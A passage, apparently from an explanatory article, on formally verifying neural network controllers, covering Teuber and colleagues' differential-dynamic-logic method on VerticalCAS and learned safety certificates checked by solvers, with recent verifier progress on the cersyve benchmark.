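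The method of Teuber and colleagues requires an existing safety proof for a set of permitted control actions. The proof must be written in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Their largest example is VerticalCAS, with three state variables and networks of 270 neurons. Each of the two successful proofs took about 20 minutes. In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of network inputs, which is faster than the number of cells in a grid grows. They report much better performance in practice.

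The last alternative is a learned certificate, a function of the state that proves safety if it meets certain conditions. For example, it might have to be positive at every initial state, negative at every unsafe state, and stay positive from one step to the next. A neural network learns the function from sampled states, and a solver then checks the conditions for all states. Abate argues that this could reduce the state-space explosion because the method never constructs a finite abstraction. The hard parts are then finding a certificate and checking it over the whole continuous state space.

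These checks have improved quickly. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that related work on unlimited-time safety had not handled networks with more than 30 neurons in similar settings. By 2026, three verifiers could settle all the certificate problems in the cersyve benchmark, which have up to six state variables.
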